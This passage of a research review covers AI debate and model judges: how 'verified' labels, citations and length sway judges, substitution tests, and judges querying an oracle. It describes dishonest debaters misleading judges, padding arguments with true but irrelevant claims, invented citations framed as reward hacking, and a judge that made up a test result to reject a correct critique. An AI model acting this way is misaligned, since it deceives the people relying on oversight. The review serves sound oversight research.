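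Llama, Claude and GPT therefore seem to have become warier of any claim, true or false, that came with an invented citation. This was somewhat reasonable, because half the citations came from a different field than the claim. The prestige of the journal made almost no difference to any model. These models were answering questions rather than judging debates, but the results suggest that a cue may not always make a judge more likely to believe a claim.

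*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) comes closest to a test of labels. It gave judges two answers, each labelled with an author, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled "expert" and the second "unknown" than when the labels were reversed. With "human" in place of "expert", the difference was 7 points.

The judges' written explanations rarely mentioned these labels. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the explanations never mentioned them. Similarly, when Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a single passage was, the ratings had little to do with which passages won. An experimenter therefore can't find out what swayed a judge by asking it.

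Having the judge write out the evidence does not guarantee that its verdict will reflect that evidence either. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. When they gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, they had usually listed the counterevidence. Two open-weight judges had listed it less often, in 47% and 35% of such cases.

An official-looking label can even stop a judge from using a text it can read. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to check answers that cited internet standards. In 24 cases, a newer standard had replaced the cited one, and the judge could work this out from the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers then added a line from an incomplete record, which listed the old standard as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the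 24 errors with the texts alone but only 1 with the added line. GPT-5.5 dropped from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0.

Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Presenting the line as an unverified note restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but also brought back false alarms.

A "verified" label in a debate could have the same effect. Even an accurate label shows only that the quoted words are in the story, but a judge might think it confirms the debater's claim. So a current judge may give the labels too much weight, although the judges in Khan and colleagues' 2024 study sometimes gave them too little. The comparison with Shah and colleagues' study is imperfect because their judges had other evidence to use, while a debate judge has only the arguments.

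### People and models judging the same citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared how people and four open models judged the same pairs of answers to scientific questions. *SciArena* (2025) supplied 12,249 of the pairs and ResearchQA supplied 169. Only the people could look at the cited sources. The table shows by how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

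| Feature | Collection | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | *SciArena* | +1.8 | +5.2 to +7.5 |
| More varied sources | ResearchQA | +11.7 | +7.8 for Llama, +8.8 for Gemma, not significant for Qwen and Skywork |
| More citations | *SciArena* | −3.5 | −12.8 for Skywork, −2.1 for Llama, not significant for Gemma and Qwen |
| More citations | ResearchQA | −6.5 | Not significant |
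| Citations that don't match the reference list | ResearchQA | −10.1 | Not significant |
| Greater length | ResearchQA | +21.4 | +5.9 to +11.2 for three models, not significant for Skywork |

The models were more superficial than people in some ways but not others. On ResearchQA, people preferred longer answers more strongly than the models did. On the much larger *SciArena* set, people had no clear preference for length, while Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers. Only people penalised citations that did not match the reference list, which are the clearest sign of bad evidence in the table.

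Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. When they shuffled the words of the titles or changed the years, the models' preference for that answer fell by 6 to 20 points. When they mixed up the web addresses, so that titles pointed to the wrong sources, it fell by only 2 to 4 points. Wrong years in the past reduced the preference more than years in the future, which are obviously impossible. The damage affected the models' choices, but the size of the effect did not match the seriousness of the fault.

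Members of the public may be no better at this. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from people comparing the answers of AI search systems. In a sample of about 800 conversations, citations that supported the claims they were attached to were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285, where zero means no association). The coefficient for irrelevant citations was almost as high, at 0.273. These are only correlations, and a system that cites more may be better in other ways. The researchers who voted in *SciArena* preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed, so expertise probably helps, although the two sites also attract different questions.

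In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a model to choose between answers using only the surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. In 86% of cases, it preferred answers from models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, because those answers contained more citations. Post-training had also raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. In a hidden-text debate, the quote check exposes inventions, but it does not stop a judge from favoring a debater who cites more.

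### Four substitution tests

An experimenter can measure how much these cues matter in a debate by editing finished transcripts and asking the judge for new verdicts. In the invented story used earlier, Captain Dorsey turned her ship around because the pumps failed, although her crew had threatened to mutiny if she did. Suppose the story also contains the sentence "The doctor had sailed with Dorsey for eleven years."

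The debater with the right answer writes 140 words and quotes "The pumps failed at noon, and Dorsey turned the ship for home", which the program labels as verified. The debater with the wrong answer, that the crew forced her to turn back, writes 80 words. It quotes "They threatened to mutiny unless I turned back", which the program labels as unverified because one word is different. The judge picks the right answer. The experimenter then makes four copies of the debate, with one change in each:

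| Test | Change | What it would show if the judge now picked the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the labels | Delete both labels and the instructions about them | The judge needed the labels to choose between the quotes |
| Swap the labels | Mark the pumps quote as unverified and the mutiny quote as verified | The labels outweigh everything else in the arguments |
| Substitute an irrelevant quote | Replace the pumps quote with the sentence about the doctor, still labelled as verified | The judge had been using what the pumps quote said |
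| Equalise the length | Bring both arguments to 110 words, keeping the same quotes and claims | The extra words had been helping the right side |

The judge should give the labels weight even when they are secretly false, because it cannot see the story and the experimenter has told it that the labels are reliable. A judge that changes its verdict when the labels are removed or swapped has therefore not necessarily made a mistake. These two tests measure how much weight the judge gives the labels. If swapping them never changes a verdict, the judge is ignoring them, which is more worrying because it would then believe invented quotes.

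The irrelevant quote is a better test of whether the look of evidence fools the judge. The label is true and the quote is useless, so a careful judge should treat the argument as if it had no quote at all. A single unchanged verdict proves little, since the rest of the argument may have been convincing enough. The experimenter therefore needs a version without the quote, and enough debates to compare win rates. Let *n* be the debater's win rate with no quote, *i* its win rate with an irrelevant verified quote, and *r* its win rate with the relevant one:

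effect of the quote's look = *i* − *n*

effect of its content = *r* − *i*

If the win rates are 60%, 66% and 78%, having any verified quote adds 6 points and its content adds another 12, so a third of the quote's benefit comes from its look. The experimenter should also measure this for debaters with wrong answers, because they are the ones who would use an irrelevant quote to mislead the judge.

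Some precautions make the results easier to interpret:

1. Use only the first round, in which neither debater has seen the other's argument. In later rounds, the opponent may discuss a quote that the experimenter has removed. Then run new debates in which the opponent can answer the irrelevant quote, since pointing out its irrelevance is the opponent's job.
2. Include an edit that should not matter, such as replacing the pumps quote with another passage that supports the same answer equally well. Shah and colleagues paired each faulty answer with correct ones that looked similar, including the same citation at an earlier date, when it was still valid. Without such controls, a judge that objects to everything would seem careful.
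3. Ask people to confirm that each substitute is irrelevant. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) altered legal citations so that they would no longer support the claim, and its human annotators agreed that this had worked in only 84–88% of cases.
4. Judge the unchanged debates a second time to see how many verdicts change by chance, and use both orders to cancel position bias.
5. Count the changes in each direction. If 30 verdicts out of 200 move towards the side that gained a label and 10 move away from it, the net shift is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6.

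Nobody appears to have published the label tests or the irrelevant-quote test for a hidden-text debate. Khan and colleagues ran debates without quotes, but this removed the evidence along with the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* swapped labels about authorship, which don't indicate whether a quotation is genuine, and *Is this Citation on Point?* tested legal citations without a debate. Length has been studied more, but longer arguments in the 2024 tournament could also contain more content, so the effect of length alone is still unknown.

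The irrelevant-quote test seems the most valuable of the four, because no improvement to the quote check would catch a quote that is genuine but irrelevant. A tool that confirms facts for the judge would have the same gap. The tests also need little computation. Each debate has seven versions, counting the original, the four altered copies, the version without a quote and the control edit. Judging 200 debates in both orders therefore takes 2,800 short verdicts, and the debaters do not have to argue again.

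## Giving the judge a tool to check claims

A judge with its own checking tool must choose which claims to test, and it can test claims that neither debater supported with a quote. It cannot choose what the program checks when it reads "verified" labels instead.

Such a tool could fill two gaps in the quote check. The judge could search the whole story to confirm that it never mentions brain implants, which no quotation can show. The judge could also see how a shortened quote continues. But it might use its checks on claims that don't matter, or draw the wrong conclusion from the answers.

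### The four steps of a check

Take the invented story about Captain Dorsey, whose crew threatened to mutiny if she turned back. One debater says she did so because the pumps failed, and the other says the crew forced her. Suppose the judge can ask a program with access to the story whether the story supports a given statement. It then has to do four things:

1. **Pick the claim that decides the case.** Both debaters may accept that the crew threatened to mutiny, so confirming this would not help. They disagree about what the crew wanted.
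2. **Phrase the query.** "The crew threatened to mutiny" would get a "yes" that seems to favour the wrong answer. "The crew threatened to mutiny unless Dorsey turned back" would get a "no", which exposes it. A query should also contain only one claim. If the judge asks whether the pumps failed and flooded the hold, a "no" does not tell it which half is wrong.
3. **Read the answer.** A "no" could mean that the story contradicts the statement, or only that it never mentions it.
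4. **Weigh the answer.** The judge has to decide how far one answer should change its mind, given the other arguments and the chance that the tool is wrong.

Professional fact-checkers work in a similar way. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) turns their skills into written instructions for AI agents. The instructions cover how to split a complex claim into separate questions, choose which to investigate first, refine a search, handle a lack of evidence and decide when to stop. They also require the agent to look for counter-evidence, to reduce confirmation bias. A debate judge could do the same by testing claims from both the side it favours and the side it doubts.

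### An experiment with a limited number of queries

An experiment published in April 2026 suggests that a few checks can do more harm than good. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three imaginary continents, including their states, political systems and history. The debaters had to combine several facts about these worlds to answer each of 106 questions. The questions left room for argument because they were neither trivia nor logic puzzles. Each had a right answer and a plausible wrong one, which came with a suggested line of argument.

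Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge, either another copy of the same model or the smaller Llama 3 8B, read only the transcript. It could then send a fixed number of queries to an "oracle", a further copy of the 70B model that could read the description. Each query asked whether the text supported an assertion, and the oracle had to answer "yes", "no" if the text contradicted it, or "not addressed".

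The table shows how often the judge chose the wrong answer.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates) | 0% | Not tested |

With one or two queries, the 70B judge was wrong more than four times as often as with none. Five queries raised its error rate less, and with 20 it made no mistakes. The 8B judge also did worse with queries than without, at every budget for which it has a result. It has no result for 20 queries because asking many questions exceeded its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

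### How a check can mislead

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries and wrongly with them. About 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes involved a wrong answer from the oracle. In one debate, the judge asked whether a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The text says the Directorate paid, but not whether anyone disputed the penalty. The oracle should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which made a true claim by the honest debater look made up. The query contributed to the error because it combined the payment with the absence of a dispute. If the judge had asked only about the payment, the right answer would have been "yes".

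The 8B judge usually failed in a different way. In about 80% of its new mistakes, it asked the oracle about something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, and took the "yes" as a reason to believe that debater's whole case. For example, one debate was about whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The right answer was "strengthened", because the Compact learned to smelt iron and the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue as trade moved to the sea. The dishonest debater argued that the Confederacy still controlled the passes. If the judge checked this and the oracle confirmed it, the judge would learn that the debater had told the truth about the passes, but not whether they were still worth much with so much less toll revenue.

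A judge can also give a relevant answer too much weight. Suppose the oracle is right with probability *q*, and its answer on a decisive claim goes against the side the judge favours. The judge should then revise the odds that its first opinion was right:

new odds = old odds × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

The experimenter did not report the oracle's accuracy, so this example assumes 90%. Without queries, the 70B judge was right in 98.1% of debates, or odds of about 52 to 1. A contrary answer from the oracle would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1, or 85%, so the judge should keep its verdict. The 8B judge started with odds of 4.4 to 1, and the same answer would reduce its chance of being right to 33%, so it should change its verdict. If the 70B judge always deferred to this oracle on decisive claims, it would be wrong 10% of the time instead of 1.9%. A judge that is already accurate therefore needs either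 a very reliable tool or the ability to overrule it.

### How much the experiment proves

Three debates on the same question are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 318. Even if each question counted only once, the 70B judge's increase from 1.9% to 8.8% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is probably real. The 8B judge's largest increase, 7.5 points, would have a margin of about 11 points and could be due to chance. These margins are somewhat too wide because the judges read the same transcripts at each budget.

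The perfect score with 20 queries is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge with an error rate of 1.9% would get all 39 debates right almost half the time. The result suggests that 20 queries are better than one or two, but not that they are better than none.

The oracle's errors caused much of the harm to the 70B judge. With one query, the judge got 28 debates wrong instead of 6, so at least 22 of those mistakes were new. If a perfect oracle had prevented 60% of the new mistakes, about 11 to 15 mistakes would have remained. That is still around twice as many as with no queries, but a difference this small could be due to chance. A better oracle would help the 8B judge less, since most of its new mistakes followed correct answers from the oracle.

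The tool also had little to correct in this experiment, because the dishonest debater was a poor liar. In the debate about the blockade, it admitted that the Compact's iron output had overtaken its old bronze output, and called this "misleading". It also admitted that the Confederacy had lost toll revenue. A bolder liar would have denied both, and a single query could have caught it. The debaters did not give verified quotes, so a liar could have invented facts freely. Checking would probably be more valuable against such an opponent than it was here. But a debater trained to win against a judge with an oracle might learn to fill its speeches with true, irrelevant claims for the judge to confirm.

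### When judges test a critic's claims

A judge can check some claims by reasoning alone if nothing is hidden from it, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments with programming problems and visual puzzles. The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the model that had proposed the solution.

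The table compares this with how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 over consultancy. Macro-F1 averages the judge's score for identifying right solutions and its score for identifying wrong ones.

| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate | Judge checked, critic's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
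| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% | 25% |

In the two pairs where debate did not help, the judge checked less after a critic had spoken and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. But these critics also had no advantage over the judge, so the study cannot show whether more checking would have made debate useful. The checking rates are also approximate, because nobody compared the reviewing model's ratings with a person's.

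One programming problem shows what a successful check looks like. The task was to build a tree of *n* connected points in which the sizes of all the branches, counting the whole tree as one, add up to a given *s*. The proposed program rejected *s* only if it was smaller than *n* or too large. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem and one trivial case, and accepted the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out that the sum can never be smaller than 2*n* − 1. The judge worked this out for itself and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest possible sum for three points is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program would have accepted 3, so the judge correctly rejected the program. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the judge could do this without being an expert programmer, because it only had to check the critic's bound and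 trace a small example.

In another problem, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when *n* = 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, appeared to check this in a table of test cases, but it made up the result, using a special rule for *n* = 0 that the program did not contain. It then rejected the critic's warning with 99% confidence.

Some judges did check but tested the wrong thing. In the visual puzzles, which ask for a rule that turns one grid into another, 89–100% of the wrong solutions that judges accepted were accepted because the judge adopted the proposer's rule. These judges worked through the proposer's examples but didn't test the rule on the grid in question.

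Telling a judge to verify claims does not reliably help. The original instructions told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. When Elasky and colleagues removed them, Qwen3.5-35B's score rose by 8.2 points in consultancy but barely changed in debate, so debate's lead fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. In one case under the original instructions, the judge had overruled a proposer and a critic who both correctly said that a program worked. It claimed that the program would overwrite the wrong item in a list, although the preceding line of code prevented this. But removing the instructions made gpt-oss-20B worse in every procedure, partly because it more often gave its verdict in a form that the researchers' software could not read. The instructions therefore need testing on each judge.

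### Mistakes that a lookup would not fix

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues examined why Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had got 24 debates wrong. It could see everything the debaters could. Twelve of the debates were about logic puzzles from a set called PrOntoQA, in which the judge has to decide what follows from statements such as "Fae is a cat". In 11 of the 12, the judge made the logical error itself, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. It got the twelfth wrong because the honest debater argued poorly.

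The other twelve debates used questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions:

| Cause of the mistake | Debates |
|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited this | 6 |
| The honest debater argued badly | 2 |
| The dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question | 2 |
| The judge made a logical error | 1 |
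| The judge needed outside information | 1 |

A tool for looking up facts would clearly have helped in only one of the 24 cases. The sample shows that a judge can be given the decisive point and fail to use it. It can't be used to estimate how common each kind of mistake is in hidden-text debates, where judges lack much more information.

Fact-checking systems fail in the same way. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a single open model with 9 billion parameters judged 293 claims. One search of a small collection of relevant passages found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Letting the model plan further searches took two to nine times as many model calls and brought no consistent gain.

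The one-search system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide in 15 of these cases, and in the other 18 a program overturned its verdict for not meeting a set of rules. One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour what workers have contributed to the country. The judge found a sentence that contradicted this and correctly explained why the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The program changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim.

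Evidence was harder to find in the full collections, which included about twenty million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate searching did not recover the loss. A hidden story of 5,000 words is closer in size to the small collections, so the query the judge chooses and how it reads the answer probably matter more than the quality of the search.

### Judges with web search and code

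Outside debate, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) found in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* that web search and code execution helped model judges choose the better of two responses. A model first decides which tools suit the responses. The fact-checking tool splits each response into single facts and looks up every one, while the coding tool runs the programs. The judge reads the results before giving its verdict. Because the fact-checker tests every claim, the judge does not have to guess which one is decisive.

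The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with the correct choice, with a basic set of instructions and with a more detailed one.

| Responses | Instructions | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, one with added errors | Basic | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, one with added errors | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Solutions to hard programming problems | Detailed | 38% | 72% |
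| Solutions from the maths set RewardMATH | Detailed | 88% | 93% |

On factual answers, better instructions improved the judge almost as much as search did, and search added little once the instructions were good. The largest gain was in programming, where running the code tests fairly directly whether it works. Without tools, the judge had scored below 50% on programming, probably because it preferred the style of the wrong solutions, which GPT-4 had written. On another set of maths problems, which GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judge with detailed instructions and no tools beat every judge with tools.

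Tools also made the judges worse at simple programming problems, by up to 9 points. GPT-4o had scored above 97% on these without help. Similarly, the 70B judge in the oracle experiment rarely made mistakes on its own, and an imperfect tool introduced new ones.

When Findeis and colleagues let GPT-4o use search and code as it wished, without the surrounding steps, its accuracy did not noticeably improve on any of four sets of questions. It also often failed to give its verdict in the required form. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much better at using tools, so they may need less guidance.

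### Letting the debaters choose what to check

In theory, a judge needs very few checks. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of a debate transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right answer. For any problem that an efficient debate can settle, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of bits. The counting-primes debate works on the same principle by narrowing the dispute to a single number.

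In the oracle experiment, the judge could make a few checks but had to find the decisive claim itself, although it knew less about the text than either debater. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a procedure in which the debaters narrow the dispute for the judge. One debater makes a series of claims about the steps of a computation, and the other cross-examines it. If they reach a claim they cannot agree on, the judge consults an oracle about that claim alone and awards the debate to whichever side is right about it.

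A hidden-text debate could borrow this idea by letting each debater nominate the opposing claim it most wants the judge to check, and letting both comment on the result. An honest debater can read the text, so it should know which of its opponent's claims are false. The dishonest debater would probably nominate something ambiguous, as in the Directorate query, so the tool should return the relevant passage as well as a "yes" or "no". The judge and both debaters could then see if the tool had misread the passage. Nobody appears to have tested this.

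Some systems give the tools only to the debaters. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), one debater searches a fixed collection of documents and the other searches the web. If they cannot agree, a judge decides after reading the debate, the evidence they found and a score for how consistent and relevant their arguments were. The judge doesn't have to choose what to check. But when a debater tries to mislead, the judge again depends on the opponent to find whatever that debater left out.

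Anyone who adds a checking tool should judge the same debates with and without it, and count how many verdicts change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Average accuracy alone could hide new mistakes if the tool also corrects old ones. It is also worth comparing a sample of the tool's answers with the text, because a judge that is right 98% of the time has little to gain from a tool that is right 90% of the time.

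### People and models with the same tool

No published study appears to compare people and models as debate judges using the same checking tool. Carro and colleagues compared how much people and models gained from debate, but gave neither a tool.

*CANDY* (2025), a fact-checking study, tested people on 140 questions about Chinese misinformation. Some used a search engine, some used GPT-4o, and some used GPT-4o with web search. On questions from before the model's training data ended, GPT-4o alone was right 78% of the time. People who used it were right 79–85% of the time, depending on their education, and 81–88% when it could also search. On later questions, the model alone was right 71% of the time, people who used it 74–83%, and people who used it with search 77–87%. People did better with GPT-4o than with the search engine. However, GPT-4o could not search when it worked alone, so the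 study does not show whether people or models make better use of search.

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) gave people and models the same background information about the sources behind a claim. The human part, with only four researchers and 20 claims, suggested that unreliable or AI-generated background can make people's judgments worse. Participants received the information without asking for it, so the study tested how they weighed evidence but not how they chose what to check.

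In Findeis and colleagues' test on long factual answers, three non-experts chose correctly 77% of the time when they picked a side, and called 18% of the pairs a tie. The best judges with tools were right around 80% of the time. But the researchers don't report giving the non-experts the same fact-checking tool, so the difference may come more from the tool than from the judge.

A fair comparison would give people and models the same transcripts, the same oracle and the same number of queries. It would also record which claims each chose to check, because the oracle experiment showed that a judge can ask a poor question and still get a correct answer.

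## Deciding between human and model judges

Khan and colleagues had people and models judge the same debates about a text hidden from the judges. The debates included verified quotes, but neither kind of judge had a checking tool. In these trials, which ran from November 2023 to January 2024, people were right more often than GPT-4-Turbo, the best model judge. In later experiments without a hidden text, models often did as well as people or better. The choice of judge therefore depends a good deal on whether the judge could already know the answer.

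### How people did with a hidden text

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, an annotation company, and kept 21 after a training and test phase. They chose people who tended to agree with the other judges and explained their verdicts well. They ignored how often each person was right, because someone overseeing a real system would have no answer key for selecting judges.

After five weeks of pilots, the judges spent four weeks on 47 new questions and gave 953 judgements. They got no feedback during those four weeks, so they could not learn from their mistakes. Counting the training and the pilots, they gave 6,476 judgements in more than a thousand hours, an average of at least nine minutes each.

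| What the judge had | People's accuracy | People's gain (points) | GPT-4-Turbo's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | – | – |
| Consultancy | 78% | 18 | 6 |
| Debate | 88% | 28 | 28 |

Consultancy raised people's accuracy three times as much as GPT-4-Turbo's. People's accuracy of 78% means that they believed right consultants about 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 8 points for GPT-4-Turbo. Their accuracy was not significantly different in consultancies where GPT-4-Turbo had asked all the questions and the person only read the transcript, so better questions don't explain their lead. They seem to have been better at noticing that a one-sided case was weak, or less willing to go along with it.

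Debate raised the accuracy of both human judges and GPT-4-Turbo by 28 percentage points. These equal gains don't establish that they were equally good at weighing evidence, because people started from a higher baseline and had fewer mistakes left to correct. Debate removed 70% of people's errors, lowering their error rate from 40% to 12%, and 53% of GPT-4-Turbo's.

The human baseline is also uncertain because it comes from a separate trial in January 2024, with 480 judgements on 24 questions, none of which were in the main test. If people could have guessed 65% of the main test questions correctly, their gain from debate would shrink to 23 points. Because they did better than chance without any text, some of their final accuracy probably came from a sense of which answer sounded right. The human trials had no version without quotes or without labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain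 came from reading the quotes carefully.

### How much of the gap people closed

The performance gap recovered is harder to calculate for people than for models, because Khan and colleagues did not give their human judges the full stories. They borrowed a figure from the team that built QuALITY, whose readers scored 89% on the hard questions with the text in front of them. With 89% as the ceiling, debate recovered nearly everything:

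(88 − 60) ÷ (89 − 60) = 97%

However, Khan and colleagues had kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly. The ceiling for those questions must be higher than 89%, and if it is 100%, the result is much less impressive:

(88 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 70%

The true ceiling is probably somewhere between the lower and higher ones, since a new reader would still occasionally misread a story. With a ceiling of 95%, debate would recover 80% of the gap. Consultancy recovered 62% under the lower ceiling and 45% under the higher one. For both protocols, these figures are higher than GPT-4-Turbo's, which were 62% for debate and 13% for consultancy, but 47 questions are too few to measure the difference precisely.

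### Why people chose the wrong answer

The human judges gave 161 wrong verdicts, roughly 100 in consultancies (22% of all consultancies) and 60 in debates (12% of all debates). Khan and colleagues read each transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then recorded what had contributed to the mistake. A single mistake could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

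| Cause | Wrong verdicts in debates | Wrong verdicts in consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The side with the right answer chose poor quotes | 67% | 13% |
| The debater with the right answer did not respond properly to its opponent | 26% | – |
| The right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread the arguments or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The story only implied the right answer | 14% | 4% |
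| The arguments were hard to follow | 9% | 1% |
| The judge could not draw the key evidence out of the consultant | – | 74% |
| The judge went along with the consultant without plausible evidence | – | 14% |

The main problem in debates was that the honest debater often failed to quote a sentence from the story that proved its answer or disproved the opponent's claim, or repeated an old quote instead. Judges made an invalid leap of logic in only 2% of these cases and followed a mistaken intuition in 5%. A more attentive judge might have avoided about a quarter of the mistakes, but better quotes could have prevented far more.

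The percentages may make the debaters look somewhat worse than they were. The researchers knew the right answer when they looked for missed quotes, so a sentence that seemed decisive to them might not have convinced the judge. The pattern still fits the results of another trial, in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo debated. People were less accurate with these weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo.

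That trial also showed a difference between what persuades people and what persuades models. To model judges, this version of Claude 2.1 was 139 Elo points more persuasive than GPT-3.5-Turbo and 62 points less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo. Yet human judges did about equally well whether the debaters were Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The trial had 519 judgements but only 32 questions, so it can't rule out a small difference. Still, someone who picks debaters by how well they persuade a model should check that people find them useful too.

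### Confidence and questions

A judge is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident. Khan and colleagues asked people to state their confidence, from 5% to 95%, and found them underconfident in debates. In debates without questions, people gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

This also tells us about the verdicts they set aside. If overall accuracy was 88%, the less confident third must have been right about 77% of the time:

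(0.88 − 0.65 × 0.94) ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.77

So the human judges often doubted themselves when they were right, but their doubts still helped identify the verdicts more likely to be wrong. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts in every procedure. Keeping only its most confident verdicts improved accuracy less than it did for the humans, especially in consultancy, where accuracy stayed fairly low even among those few verdicts. The confidence scale explains part of the difference, because a person who is right 88% of the time and can't report more than 95% confidence has little room to be overconfident.

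People were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished debate. This surprised the researchers, who had expected questions to steer the debaters towards whatever the judge was unsure about. Model judges became less accurate when a model asked questions. Leaving questions out also lets several people judge the same transcript.

In the survey of human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes, and 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies. None said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. GPT-4-Turbo, by contrast, was most accurate after one or two rounds. The survey records only what people believed about their own judging, and it predates the final version of the debaters.

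### Pooling several people's votes

Between four and eight people judged each question under each procedure, so Khan and colleagues could test different ways of combining the verdicts. The best methods added up the judges' confidence in each answer, sometimes squaring it first to give confident judges more weight. These methods raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%, or one or two wrong answers out of 47.

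If five judges were each right 88% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 98.6% of the time. Majority votes by people came fairly close to this, unlike repeated votes from GPT-4-Turbo, so different people evidently misjudge different debates.

Khan and colleagues do not settle whether pooling votes mainly corrects the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. When judges ask their own questions, each sees a slightly different debate, and a debater that misses the best quote in one may find it in another. Pooling votes on a single transcript could therefore help less.

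Individual judges also varied less in debates than in consultancies, where some were much easier to fool than others. The choice of judge matters less when an opposing debater is pointing out the lies.

### Claims that people already have opinions about

The judges of hidden-text debates had no reason to care about the answers to questions about fiction. Rahman and colleagues instead chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They used 121 true or false claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. The 68 judges came from a survey of 650 people. Half broadly accepted the scientific consensus, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

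Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim, and the judge could ask them questions. The debaters could cite web pages that the researchers had collected from both reliable sources and sources of misinformation, so even an accurate citation might lead to a false article. The judge could not open these pages. The debaters tagged their own evidence as "verified", as instructed, so the tag guaranteed much less than the label in a hidden-text debate.

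Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both groups of judges gained about 7 points from debate. Consultancy did the most harm when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of those judges kept the right answer.

The comparison somewhat favours debate. The consultancies came first, and the researchers then chose for the debates the 51 of the 68 participants who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. This can't account for all of debate's advantage, since judges' accuracy before the debates was only about 2 points higher than before the consultancies.

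In this study, people were overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Compared with that, people did slightly better after debates (0.231) and considerably worse after consultancies (0.335). Human judges are therefore not generally underconfident, though they were in the hidden-text debates. That underconfidence may have depended on trained judges, reliable quotes and questions nobody had an opinion about.

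### Models on the same claims

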